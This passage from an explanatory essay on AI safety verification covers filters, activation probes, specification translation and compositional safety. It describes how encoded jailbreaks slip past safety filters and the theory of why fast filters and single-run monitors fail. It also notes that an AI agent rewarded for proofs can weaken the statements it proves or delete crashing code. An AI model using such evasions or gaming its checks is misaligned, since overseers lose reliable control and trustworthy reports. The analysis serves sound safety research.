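The theorem refutes the claim that some fast outside filter is safe for every AI model. It does not show that a particular filter fails for a particular model, because the model in the proof has a decoding routine that Ball and colleagues built into it. They call its behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological". An ordinary language model has no such routine and would answer the everyday question.

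They give two reasons to take the result seriously anyway. First, a regulator or customer without access to an AI model's internals would want a filter that works whatever those internals are, and the theorem rules out such a filter. Second, some weaknesses that once seemed artificial later caused real losses, such as the flaw that an attacker used in 2016 to steal over 60 million dollars through contracts on the Ethereum network. The first reason is more persuasive, because a precedent shows that a strange construction can matter but not how often it does.

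The proof does not establish Quanta Magazine's conclusion that the results hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The magazine has better support for a weaker claim, that ordinary AI models can decode text that their safeguards miss. Fairoze and colleagues showed this by hiding requests under a simple encoding and getting forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots. Fairoze told the magazine that the attack used no cryptography, so it is not an instance of the theorem.

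In the main proof by Ball and colleagues, the AI model answers the hidden request in plain text, which an output filter could read. They therefore prove a separate result for output filters, which covers even those that run for longer than the AI model. This result assumes that harm can be very difficult to recognise. The answer contains a hidden puzzle, and solving it reveals the harm, but only the outside world has enough time to do so. They accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are closer to that easy case than a business plan whose bad consequences appear years later.

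#### The conference version

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) revises the 2025 version for a conference and keeps the same main theorem. The 2025 version included two further theorems in which the AI model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a public one. With this cooperation, the attacks defeat any polynomial-time filter, even one that runs no faster than the AI model. The main text of the 2026 version omits these two theorems and emphasises that its attack needs no cooperation.

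It adds small experiments with two widely available filters and a collection of known jailbreaks. When the jailbreaks were encoded, the share that passed one filter nearly doubled or rose even more. The other filter had already let through most of them unencoded, so it had less room to get worse. The experiments support the general claim that weak filters miss encoded text, but they use simple encodings and do not test the theorem's construction.

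The conclusions differ more than the mathematics. The philosophical conclusion in 2025 was that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. In 2026 Ball and colleagues conclude that resources invested in safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability". The theorem does not establish this, because it shows only that much weaker filters fail for some AI models. It does not settle how much computing a filter needs for an AI model that nobody designed to defeat it.

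### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

The theorem depends on unproved beliefs about which problems are hard, and AI systems overturned several such beliefs in autumn 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that the time needed to solve the hardest logic problems of a certain kind grows exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Aaronson (2026) describes the algorithm that refuted it, which solves such a problem with *n* variables in a time that grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). This still grows faster than any polynomial. Ball and colleagues do not assume the hypothesis, and the algorithm is too slow to break the cryptography they assume is secure.

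Progress on factoring affects the squaring puzzle more directly, because anyone who finds *p* and *q* can use the creator's shortcut. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that attacks on 1,024-bit products of two primes have become cheaper, while products of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A puzzle's creator can therefore choose a larger *n*.

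A large quantum computer could factor even those numbers, so Ball and colleagues mention newer puzzles whose security comes from Learning With Errors, the problem of recovering a secret from equations that contain small errors. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI found a much faster quantum algorithm for versions of this problem with extra algebraic structure. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson writes that the generic version, without this structure, appears to be unaffected. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers agrees that Anthropic reported no better quantum attacks on unstructured systems, and no better attacks by ordinary computers on structured or unstructured ones.

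The theorem requires only that one kind of time-lock puzzle exists. Today's filters run on ordinary computers, and the squaring puzzle still appears secure against those, so none of these results undermines the theorem. There would be much less reason to believe that a puzzle built on the structured problems could resist quantum computers.

### Reading the AI model's internal activity

A filter that reads the AI model's internals falls outside the theorem. Anthropic's final system includes one, called a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text at each stage. If ψ is the list at some point in the text, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

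σ(*W* · ψ + *b*),

where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. An AI model has to decode a request before it can answer it, so the activations may reflect the decoded meaning even when the text conceals it.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak attempts. The probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and the two together outperformed either alone. The probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which suggests that the probe detects something the text-based classifiers miss.

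The probe also needs very little computation of its own, because it reuses what the AI model has already computed. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. This counts against the claim that a classifier needs as many resources as the model it monitors, at least when developers can read the internals of an AI model that was not built to deceive them.

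The probe falls outside the theorem but is still not guaranteed to work, because an AI model like the one in the proof might represent a decoded request in a form the probe was not trained on. A probe also works only with the AI model whose activations it was trained on, so an outside auditor would need access to that model's activations, which companies may refuse. Ball and colleagues recommend that auditors have this access.

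### The cost of encoding to the attacker

Encoded requests often produce worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly when asked normally. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, its accuracy fell to 32.3 per cent for one and 49 per cent for the other. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

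An attacker who evades the classifier therefore gets less reliable instructions for a dangerous task. But the difference between 32.3 and 49 per cent shows that the loss of accuracy varies a great deal, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find encodings that reduce it. An AI model more capable than Claude Opus 4, which dates from 2025, may lose less accuracy on the same encoding. If its classifier stays small, the model may also be able to decode more texts that the classifier cannot.

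### Normalising the text first

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before a classifier judges it. A program might replace look-alike characters, remove invisible ones or decode common formats. The school could translate every request into English, which would stop the pupil who wrote in Welsh.

The normaliser works only on encodings it recognises. If it can't translate Breton but the language model can, the next pupil can write in Breton. Adding more languages helps, but a user can also invent a code and explain it in the prompt. To decode everything the language model can, the normaliser would have to be about as capable as the model, and running it would take the computation that the filter was meant to avoid.

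Ball and colleagues prove a related limit for filters that rewrite prompts instead of just rejecting them. Their proof uses watermarks, which are hidden signals in generated text that survive certain kinds of editing. If a watermark survives every edit a filter is allowed to make, an attacker can hide a harmful request in the same way, and a specially constructed AI model will recover it. The result depends on which edits are allowed, because a filter that may replace the whole prompt can remove any hidden message, although it will also remove the user's question.

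Even for known encodings, it matters which version of the text the AI model receives. Suppose the school's translator mistranslates a Welsh request so that the English version looks harmless. If the classifier checks the English version while the tutor receives the original Welsh, they are again processing different texts. Sending the tutor the English version removes that difference, but a pupil who wanted help with Welsh homework would get a worse answer.

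## Specifications translated from natural language

A proof checker can give a correct verdict on a specification that somebody has translated badly from ordinary language, just as the classifier may give a correct verdict on the school translator's faulty version of a Welsh request. Language models increasingly do this translation, which researchers call autoformalisation, for mathematical problems, software and rules for AI agents. Sometimes the same AI model writes the specification, the proof and the formal description of the program.

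No proof can establish that such a translation is right, because a proof can only relate formal statements to each other, for example by showing that one specification implies another or that two are equivalent. The family's wish not to overspend is not a formal statement. If someone writes the wish down in logic, a checker can compare the specification with that formal version, but the formal version may itself differ from the wish. R in Jackson and Zave's formula is already a formal version of this kind.

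The original sentence may also leave open a question that the formal statement has to settle, and a translator who settles it is deciding on someone else's behalf. The family may never have considered, for example, whether the agent has "spent" a 500-euro hotel deposit that is returned a week later. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article for the verification company Runtime Verification, gives the example of a queue that several running programs share. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, someone must decide whether "correct" means that items leave in the order they arrived, that the queue never corrupts memory, or something else. They must also decide whether a request for memory can fail.

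### Four kinds of mistranslation

Suppose the family gives its travel agent this rule: except in a medical emergency, every payment must be at most 900 euros and have a parent's approval. The software records each payment as a positive amount. A faithful translation is

for every payment *p*, if not emergency(*p*), then amount(*p*) ≤ 900 and approved(*p*).

Small slips produce quite different specifications:

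| Error | Formal statement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | for every payment *p*, if amount(*p*) < 0 and not emergency(*p*), then −amount(*p*) ≤ 900 and approved(*p*) | Every agent satisfies it, because no recorded amount is negative |
| Too weak | for every payment *p*, if not emergency(*p*), then amount(*p*) ≤ 900 or approved(*p*) | The agent may pay 700 euros without approval |
| Wrong object | for every quote *q*, if not emergency(*q*), then amount(*q*) ≤ 900 and approved(*q*) | The hotel may charge more than it quoted |
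| Omitted condition | for every payment *p*, amount(*p*) ≤ 900 and approved(*p*) | The agent may not pay a hospital bill of 1,000 euros |

Omitting a condition from a specification can make it too strict, so a system that provably meets it may refuse to do something its users urgently need. Omitting an assumption can also make a statement false, and so unprovable. Adding an assumption repairs it, but if nothing can satisfy the new assumption, the statement becomes vacuous. This is an easy mistake to make. For example, someone might assume that payments are negative, as bank statements often show them, in a system where amounts are never negative.

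One error can cause another. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark that includes deliberately wrong steps of mathematical reasoning. The step was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Kimina, an AI model that translates mathematics into Lean, produced this:

`theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51`

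The symbol ℕ makes *x* a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5, so the assumption can never hold and the theorem is vacuously true. If *x* were a real number, the theorem would be false. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted a proof would conclude that the step was correct.

FaithformBench found silent corrections like this in every specially trained translator it tested. The problem was worst in the translators that did best on correct statements, possibly because nearly all the statements in their training data were true, so they learned to produce true statements even when the original was false.

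### How often translations are faithful

A computer can easily check whether a formal statement obeys the rules of its language. AI models now do well on that check, but much worse at preserving the meaning of what they translate. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of the statements, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of those that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning.

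SysMoBench tests how well AI models describe existing software in TLA+, a language for specifying systems of cooperating computers. The descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on agreement with the code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe how a program called Etcd implements the Raft protocol, it returned essentially the specification printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another case, an AI model described a program that keeps each server's latest vote, but stored the votes in a set. A set retains the old vote when a server changes its vote, whereas the real program overwrites it.

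People can check fairly definitively whether a specification agrees with code by running the program and comparing, but checking it against a sentence in ordinary language takes judgment. Researchers often give that job to another language model. Tolmach and Klaus report that AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications in a study of Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The faulty ones omitted assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. If 40 of 100 translations are unfaithful, a judge that misses a quarter of those and accepts every faithful one will rate 70 as faithful when only 60 are.

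These studies measured different tasks, so their percentages do not combine into one error rate. The company that published the article sells expertise in writing specifications, so it has an interest in concluding that specifications are the hard part. Even a low error rate matters when a system has many rules. If each of 20 rules has a 95 per cent chance of being translated faithfully, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are faithful is about 36 per cent.

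### Tests as specifications

One way to avoid translating a requirement is to use something programmers have already written in code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, a collaboration with the company Theorem that used this approach to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

Its specifications come from fuzz harnesses, the short programs that connect a fuzzer to a library. A harness takes a string of bytes, passes it to some of the library's functions and lets the fuzzer see whether anything crashes. Many open-source projects already maintain harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, a testing service from Google. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how OSS-Verify turns a harness into a theorem:

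1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for the RISC-V processor, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. Software combines this program with formal descriptions of RISC-V and Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new statement about the patched program for the agent to prove.

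The theorem is that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places the program's memory. Some harnesses also check results, for example that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. A failed check counts as a crash, so the proof covers those results too.

The project proved such theorems for 239 harness entry points in a few weeks, whereas verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. It also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes and that fuzzers are unlikely to find.

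An agent that is allowed to patch the library could make its task trivial by removing any code that might crash. OSS-Verify therefore penalises patches and gives the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for an audit.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) summarises the conditions under which the proofs apply. They cover single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget on the modelled RISC-V and Linux system, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove. The trusted computing base includes the harness, the theorem statement, the descriptions of the processor and operating system, and the Rocq checker with the platform it runs on. Nobody has to review the proofs themselves, which typically run to about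 600,000 lines. Most users run these libraries on other kinds of processor, so they also depend on the same source code behaving safely when compiled with a different compiler.

### Two reads of 40 bytes

OSS-Verify avoids errors in translating a requirement, but a harness does not specify what a library's users need. Lim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small library for reading data in pieces. The function `h_open` prepares a stream of bytes and sets the current position, *pos*, to 0. `h_read` copies the next *len* bytes into the caller's buffer and moves *pos* forward, and `h_close` ends the session. Programs are supposed to call `h_read` repeatedly until no data remains.

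If a caller asks for more bytes than remain, `h_read` should reduce the request. For a stream of *cap* bytes, the right limit is *cap* − *pos*, but the library contains this mistake:

if *len* > *cap*, then *len* becomes *cap*.

The harness opens a stream, reads once with *len* = 64 and closes the stream. *pos* is still 0 when it reads, so *cap* − *pos* equals *cap* and the wrong limit still gives the correct result. The function copies 20 bytes from a 20-byte stream and 64 bytes from a 100-byte stream. The program cannot crash on any input, and Lim and colleagues report that the OSS-Verify pipeline proves this.

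Now suppose another program opens a stream of 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes twice, which the library's rules allow.

| | First read | Second read |
|---|---|---|
| Position before the read | 0 | 40 |
| Bytes remaining | 64 | 24 |
| Bytes requested | 40 | 40 |
| Limit the library applies | 64 | 64 |
| Bytes copied | 0 to 39 | 40 to 79 |

The stream ends at byte 63, so the second read copies 16 bytes from the memory beyond it. The program may crash or disclose unrelated data, such as part of a password. The proof remains correct because the harness never reads twice.

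If a company chose this library because of the proof and then leaked data, the leak would be a boundary failure, because the company would have wrongly assumed its own program called the library the way the harness does. The error, one of the four, is that "this harness never crashes" is too weak a translation of "this library is safe to use".

Lim and colleagues invented the faulty library, but they also examined the harnesses for 29 of the 32 real libraries with published OSS-Verify proofs. On average, 22.1 per cent of the functions a library offers to other programs appeared in its harness. The figure was 58 per cent for the compression library zlib and 6.5 per cent for cJSON, which reads a common data format. A low figure means that the proof leaves out many functions, though these may have no bugs. Even a harness that calls every function may use only one sequence of calls.

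### A harness for every legal use

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with verification harnesses, which are meant to represent every legal way of using a library. Their example harness interprets its input as a list of instructions. One byte selects open, read or close, and the next gives a size. The harness skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as a read before a stream is open, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. One input encodes an open followed by two reads of 40 bytes, which crashes the library, so nobody can prove that the harness never crashes until someone fixes the library.

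To write such a harness, AI agents first extract the rules from the library's code and documentation. One agent expresses the rules about order in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. Under one of its formulas, no read occurs before the first open, or between a close and the next open. The method therefore relies on translation from natural language, which OSS-Verify had avoided. The researchers use spot checks and an AI judge to assess the formulas, and they review each harness themselves. On average, 89.3 per cent of a library's functions appear in the harnesses.

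The paper's published example also shows how easily a harness can omit a legal use. The rules allow a read of any length up to the size of the 64-byte buffer, but the new harness calculates the length as the remainder after dividing a byte by 64, which gives only 0 to 63. A proof about the new harness would not cover a 64-byte read, the only length that the old harness requests. The new harness also opens no stream longer than 255 bytes, the largest value a byte can hold, and keeps only one stream open at a time, although the paper elsewhere counts several simultaneous streams as a legal use. These gaps are easy to fix in a simplified example, but a proof about this harness would not cover every well-behaved program, contrary to the paper's claim.

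Broader specifications are also harder to prove. Because the new harness allows call sequences of any length, where the old one follows a fixed sequence, a proof needs a fact that remains true after every call. Here that fact is that *pos* never exceeds *cap*, but for a real library such facts may involve complicated structures in memory. Lim and colleagues released their harnesses as challenges for others to prove. They excluded the security libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which offer more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could properly review a harness that large.

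### Translating back and comparing translations

A person can check a formal statement by having an AI model translate it back into ordinary language, without access to the original text, and then comparing the translation with that text. This helps people who cannot read logic. For example, a parent who reads "every non-emergency payment is at most 900 euros or has approval" may notice that the "or" allows approved payments above 900 euros.

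A fluent back-translation can also hide an error. Kimina's theorem could be translated back as "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", which matches the original step exactly. The mistake was declaring *x* to be a natural number, the kind of detail a natural-sounding sentence leaves out. A useful back-translation therefore has to list every assumption and the type of every variable, even if this makes it tedious to read.

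Another method is to get two independent translations and use a solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, to check whether they are equivalent. If one translation uses "and" where the other uses "or", the solver can return an example that they treat differently, such as a payment of 700 euros without approval. The parent can then decide whether to allow that payment without reading either formula.

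Agreement is weaker evidence, because both translators can make the same mistake. AI models learn from much of the same text, so several might have answered the Etcd question with the same textbook specification of Raft. Two translators might also both assume that a refundable deposit is not a payment. The solver would then prove their statements equivalent, and nobody would ask the parent about deposits.

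### Testing a specification

People can also test a specification on cases with known answers. The family could decide in advance that a payment of 700 euros without approval should fail and that an emergency hospital bill of 1,000 euros should pass. The first case would expose the vacuous and too-weak statements in the table above, and the second would expose the omitted exception. A case where the hotel quotes 850 euros and charges 950 would expose the statement about the wrong object. Such tests take little effort, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of.

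When a formal description is supposed to match an existing program, a computer can generate the test cases. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to translate functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. The agents test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviews the work. By November 2026, this process had accepted 4,071 functions and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt memory.

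These tests show whether a copy matches the program only on the machine that runs them. One copied function calculates the length of a range of numbers, and the Lean version reproduces C's wraparound at 2⁶⁴. On 64-bit Windows, the C type has only 32 bits and wraps around at 2³², so the copy would not match the program there. A match also doesn't show that the program does what people want, because a faithful copy of a faulty function contains the same fault.

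Engineers use mutation testing to find specifications that are too weak. They deliberately introduce a fault and check whether verification fails. Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's removal of duplicate requests and found that the altered program still passed verification.

Moon and Varshney built two checks of this kind into a system in which AI models write specifications and proofs for agent software. The vacuity check strips the central argument of a proof down to almost nothing. If the verifier still accepts the proof, the theorem is too weak. In the discrimination check, an AI model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof file, which the verifier must then reject. The system runs both checks before the final verification attempt.

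Every specification passed, including one that was partly vacuous. The system had written specifications for two agents from a template with fixed fields, none of which covered the second agent's task of retrieving documents. In one run, the AI model left the closest field empty. For example, if a field lists the files an agent has read, and the safety condition is that every listed file lies inside the agent's workspace, then a list that is always empty satisfies the condition whatever the agent reads. The checks did not reveal this problem because they altered other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each safety condition applies to something that can occur.

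### Hiding the code from the specification writer

An AI model that can read a program may write a specification that merely describes what the program does, including its mistakes. Moon and Varshney prevent this with an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property receives a description of the agent's interface and a template, but no code. A later step can read the code but cannot weaken the property.

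The researchers ran the system on both agents, with and without the barrier. The empty field appeared only without the barrier, when the AI model could read the code. That model detected that the template did not fit and left the field unused. The model that could not read the code used the field in place of the missing one, so its condition still restricted something. The barrier helped here, but in a way its designers had not intended, and four runs are too few to show how often it would help.

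The barrier also makes wrong guesses about the code more likely. A writer who cannot see the family's payment software might wrongly assume that it records payments as negative amounts, and so write the vacuous statement in the table. Running cases with known answers through the real software would catch that mistake without revealing the code to the writer.

### Human review

Only the people who have a requirement can ultimately decide whether a specification expresses it, so every other method just gives them something easier to judge. Review is practical when the specification is much shorter than the proof, as it is in OSS-Verify. Lim and colleagues found that light inspection of their 29 harnesses was enough and that none needed rewriting. Nobody has independently measured how many errors such inspection misses, but the missing 64-byte read in their example suggests it misses some.

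Reviewers also need to know the system. The condition amount(*p*) < 0 looks wrong only to someone who knows how the software records payments, so a parent and the engineer who wrote the payment software may have to review the rule together. They will probably find more errors by discussing particular payments than by reading the formula.

### What changes when proofs become cheap

People wrote incomplete specifications, such as IronFleet's, long before AI models did, and nobody has shown that experts would make fewer errors on the tasks above. This raises the question of why AI translation deserves special concern.

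Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs suits language models well, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and forces the AI agent to try again. This is right when the statement is fixed, but trying again can make matters worse if the agent may also change the statement. Suppose an AI system receives 100 false claims to formalise and prove. With a sound checker, it can never prove a faithful translation of any of them, so every proof it obtains must come from a mistranslation. The more attempts it makes, the more such proofs it is likely to find. Tolmach and Klaus likewise warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. OSS-Verify prevents this by generating its theorems mechanically, and Moon and Varshney's system allows its repair step to change only the proof.

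Faster proofs also remove an accidental check on the statements being proved. Experts who spend years on a proof have many chances to notice that the statement is odd, and they have a strong reason to get it right before they begin. If an agent produces the proof in a day, nobody may think about the statement for that long. A team that once reviewed a single specification over several years might also now receive hundreds in a month, so even an unchanged error rate would leave many more misleading proofs in use. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the spread of AI-written proofs but is not very reassured to hear that someone has formally verified a system, since people mean many different things by the phrase.

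On the other hand, faster proofs make specifications easier to correct. When a proof took 20 person-years, people who discovered afterwards that its statement left out a case had reason to live with the omission. An agent can attempt the proof again within days. If OSS-Verify's users need inputs larger than 64 megabytes, for example, the project can regenerate the theorem with a higher limit and have Claude repeat the proof. Engineers can also ask an agent to prove consequences that should follow from a specification, such as that the travel agent can always pay a hospital, and recheck the specification whenever a proof fails.

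## Safe components whose combination is unsafe

Developers can translate every rule faithfully, prove every component correct and still build an unsafe system, because a component's proof usually assumes something about its neighbours. The 2017 attack on WPA2 exploited such an assumption, and *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) showed that the standard's official fix failed too. Devices could receive the key for broadcast traffic either in handshake messages or in messages that manage a power-saving mode. An attacker could combine the two, letting a device install a new key and then tricking it into reinstalling an older one. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) saw little hope of reasoning about the protocol's mechanisms separately, so they modelled them together in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*.

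### Promises that depend on other promises

Modelling everything together is often impractical, because two components with a million states each can have a trillion combined states. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids this by proving that each component behaves as specified if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is guaranteed to issue refunds only within an authorised limit, provided that a policy service supplies valid authorisation. If the service supplies a wrong limit, the guarantee no longer covers the agent's refunds.

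Write {*f*} M {*g*} for "if *f* holds, component M ensures *g*". The basic rule, as Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) set it out, is that

{*f*} M₁ {*h*} and {*h*} M₂ {*g*} together give {*f*} M₁ ∥ M₂ {*g*},

where M₁ ∥ M₂ means that the two run together. The first component's promise, *h*, is the second one's assumption, so nobody has to examine the combined states.

The rule fails if the two proofs use different versions of *h*. Suppose the family is going to London for three nights. One component searches for hotels and guarantees that it passes on only prices up to 600. The other books a room for each night and guarantees a total of at most 1,800 euros, assuming that each price it receives is at most 600. The first developer meant pounds and the second meant euros. At 1.15 euros to the pound, three nights at 600 pounds cost 2,070 euros, which is over the family's budget. Both proofs are correct,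 and if both write the condition as price ≤ 600, a program that compares the formulas will find no difference.

Choosing the assumption *h* is also hard. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that a suitable assumption always exists, because the neighbouring component's complete description can serve as one, but this saves no work. A useful assumption is much simpler than the neighbour and still strong enough for the proof. This is harder with language models because their outputs vary, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists assume-guarantee contracts for them as an open problem.

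### Circular promises

Two components often rely on each other, so each proof assumes what the other establishes. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a small example to show when this is legitimate. Two numbers, *c* and *d*, start at 0. One process repeatedly copies *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*.

Suppose one process guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and a second guarantees that *d* is always 0 if *c* is. Both guarantees hold, and both numbers stay at 0. Now suppose the guarantees are instead that *c* eventually becomes 1 if *d* does, and that *d* eventually becomes 1 if *c* does. The same two processes meet these guarantees, since each copies the other's output, but neither number ever becomes 1.

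Suppose two monitors each guarantee that the family will eventually hear about a suspicious payment, provided the other monitor eventually reports it. If each monitor reports only what the other has already reported, both guarantees are true, but neither ever reports the payment and the family hears nothing.

The "always 0" promises work because one process would have to change its number first, breaking its promise while the other was still keeping its own. A promise that something will eventually happen is not broken at any particular moment. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) makes the argument exact by requiring that if the assumption holds for the first *n* states of a run, the guarantee holds for the first *n* + 1. Both promises then hold in the first state, therefore in the first two, and so on.

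*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) considers two agents that simultaneously choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. Suppose the agents share a family's budget of 2,000 euros, and choosing 1 means paying 1,100 euros. If each agent may pay on the assumption that the other won't, both may pay, for a total of 2,200 euros. Extra state prevents both agents from breaking their promises at the same moment.

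A stricter rule could allow an agent to pay only if paying is safe whatever the other agent does. That rule is safe but forbids both payments, although the family can afford either one. Adalat and colleagues make one payment possible again by having one agent promise never to pay, which lets the other pay. Their method checks all the promises together before any agent relies on them.

### Effects that neither proof mentions

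Components can also affect each other in ways that neither description includes. Ciliberto and colleagues address this for the modules from which people build contracts for AI agents, such as one for payments and one for bookings. Each module comes with a description of what its tools can do and of what can change while they are idle. Let U be a tool in the first module and V a tool in the second, which may simply be waiting. Engineers can reuse the two modules' separate guarantees if

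Ê_UV(*i*, *w*, *s*, *w′*, *s′*) implies Ê_U(*i*₁, *w*₁, *s*₁, *w′*₁, *s′*₁) and Ê_V(*i*₂, *w*₂, *s*₂, *w′*₂, *s′*₂),

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark each module's part of the input, world and record. Running the tools together must cause no change that the separate descriptions leave out.

For instance, a merchant may collect an earlier payment while a booking call runs. This is harmless if the payment module's idle description allows for such charges. But if the hotel's booking system also charges a saved card whenever it confirms a room, the booking call changes the family's account in a way the payment module does not allow for, and the module's guarantee does not carry over to the combination.

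Permissions can combine in a similar way. Suppose one agent can read the family's passports but cannot send messages, and another can send messages but cannot read the passports. Neither can leak a passport number alone, but they can if the first passes the number to the second. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents such cases with rules that have several preconditions, for example

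{*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*,

where *f* is a forbidden ability. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ cannot reach *f*, but together they can.

Spera presents this as the first formal proof of its kind for AI capabilities, but accepts that security researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades. The paper concludes that checking components individually gives no formal guarantee about the system, however carefully people design them. This is true if nobody also checks how the components combine. The paper also provides a fast algorithm for calculating everything a combined set of abilities can reach, and assume-guarantee reasoning derives system guarantees from component proofs. Of 900 recorded runs with several tools, 42.6 per cent contained steps that needed more than one earlier result. Such joint dependencies are therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often they are dangerous.

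Checking the combination requires access to every component. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that a monitor could treat a group of agents as a single agent if it read every agent's context, but the agents may belong to different parties with separate safety mechanisms. If the passport agent belongs to the family and the messaging agent to a travel company, perhaps nobody can see both sets of permissions.

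### Properties of one run and properties of many

Separate runs of the same agent can also be unsafe in combination. A policy may permit each run individually but forbid the pattern they form.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines safety properties using traces, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces belong to the set. A safety property is a trace property whose violations appear after finitely many steps and cannot be undone. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a safety property, because a run that does this has permanently broken the rule.

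A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, where each trace records one run of a system. It classifies a system by all its possible runs together, so it can express policies that can't be checked one run at a time. Suppose a system stores a password in two parts, each useless alone. A run that reveals only one part is harmless, but anyone who sees one run reveal the first part and another reveal the second learns the password. A policy that forbids this is a 2-safety hyperproperty, which means that two finite traces are always enough to demonstrate a violation.

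Some hyperproperties can fail when a program's possible behaviours are reduced, although programmers often assume that this preserves every guarantee. For example, a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit has the same possible outputs, 0 and 1, whatever the secret is. A later version that always outputs the secret bit has fewer behaviours but reveals the secret every time. Clarkson and Schneider prove that safety hyperproperties, including 2-safety policies, cannot fail in this way.

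### The scheduling assistant

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to an assistant that arranges meetings. Its user allows it to reveal when she is free or busy, but not why. Slots 10 and 11 are both free. The assistant offers slot 10 when one of her busy slots contains an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 when that same busy slot contains a confidential interview.

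Each offer is acceptable alone, because the slot is free and the message gives no reason. But a colleague who knows the assistant's habits can infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview. The policy forbids this dependence:

for all runs *t* and *t′*, if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t′*)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*)).

Here low(*t*) is the request and other non-sensitive input, and hi(*t*) is the private information the assistant may read. D extracts the part of hi(*t*) that the assistant's purpose allows it to reveal, in this case which slots are free. obs(*t*) is the message the assistant sends, and α extracts the features of that message that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered. The two runs above have the same request and the same free slots but different offers, so together they violate the policy.

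### Why a monitor of single runs misses every violation

The main theorem in *Local Allow, Global Deny* is that a monitor which examines one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, detects no violation of this policy. The proof is short:

1. Take any run *t*, and imagine a system that can produce only *t*.
2. The policy then compares *t* only with itself. Its offer equals its own offer, so this system complies.
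3. An alarm about *t* would therefore be a false alarm, and the monitor must let *t* pass.
4. Since *t* could be any run, the monitor lets every run pass, including both runs of a violating pair.

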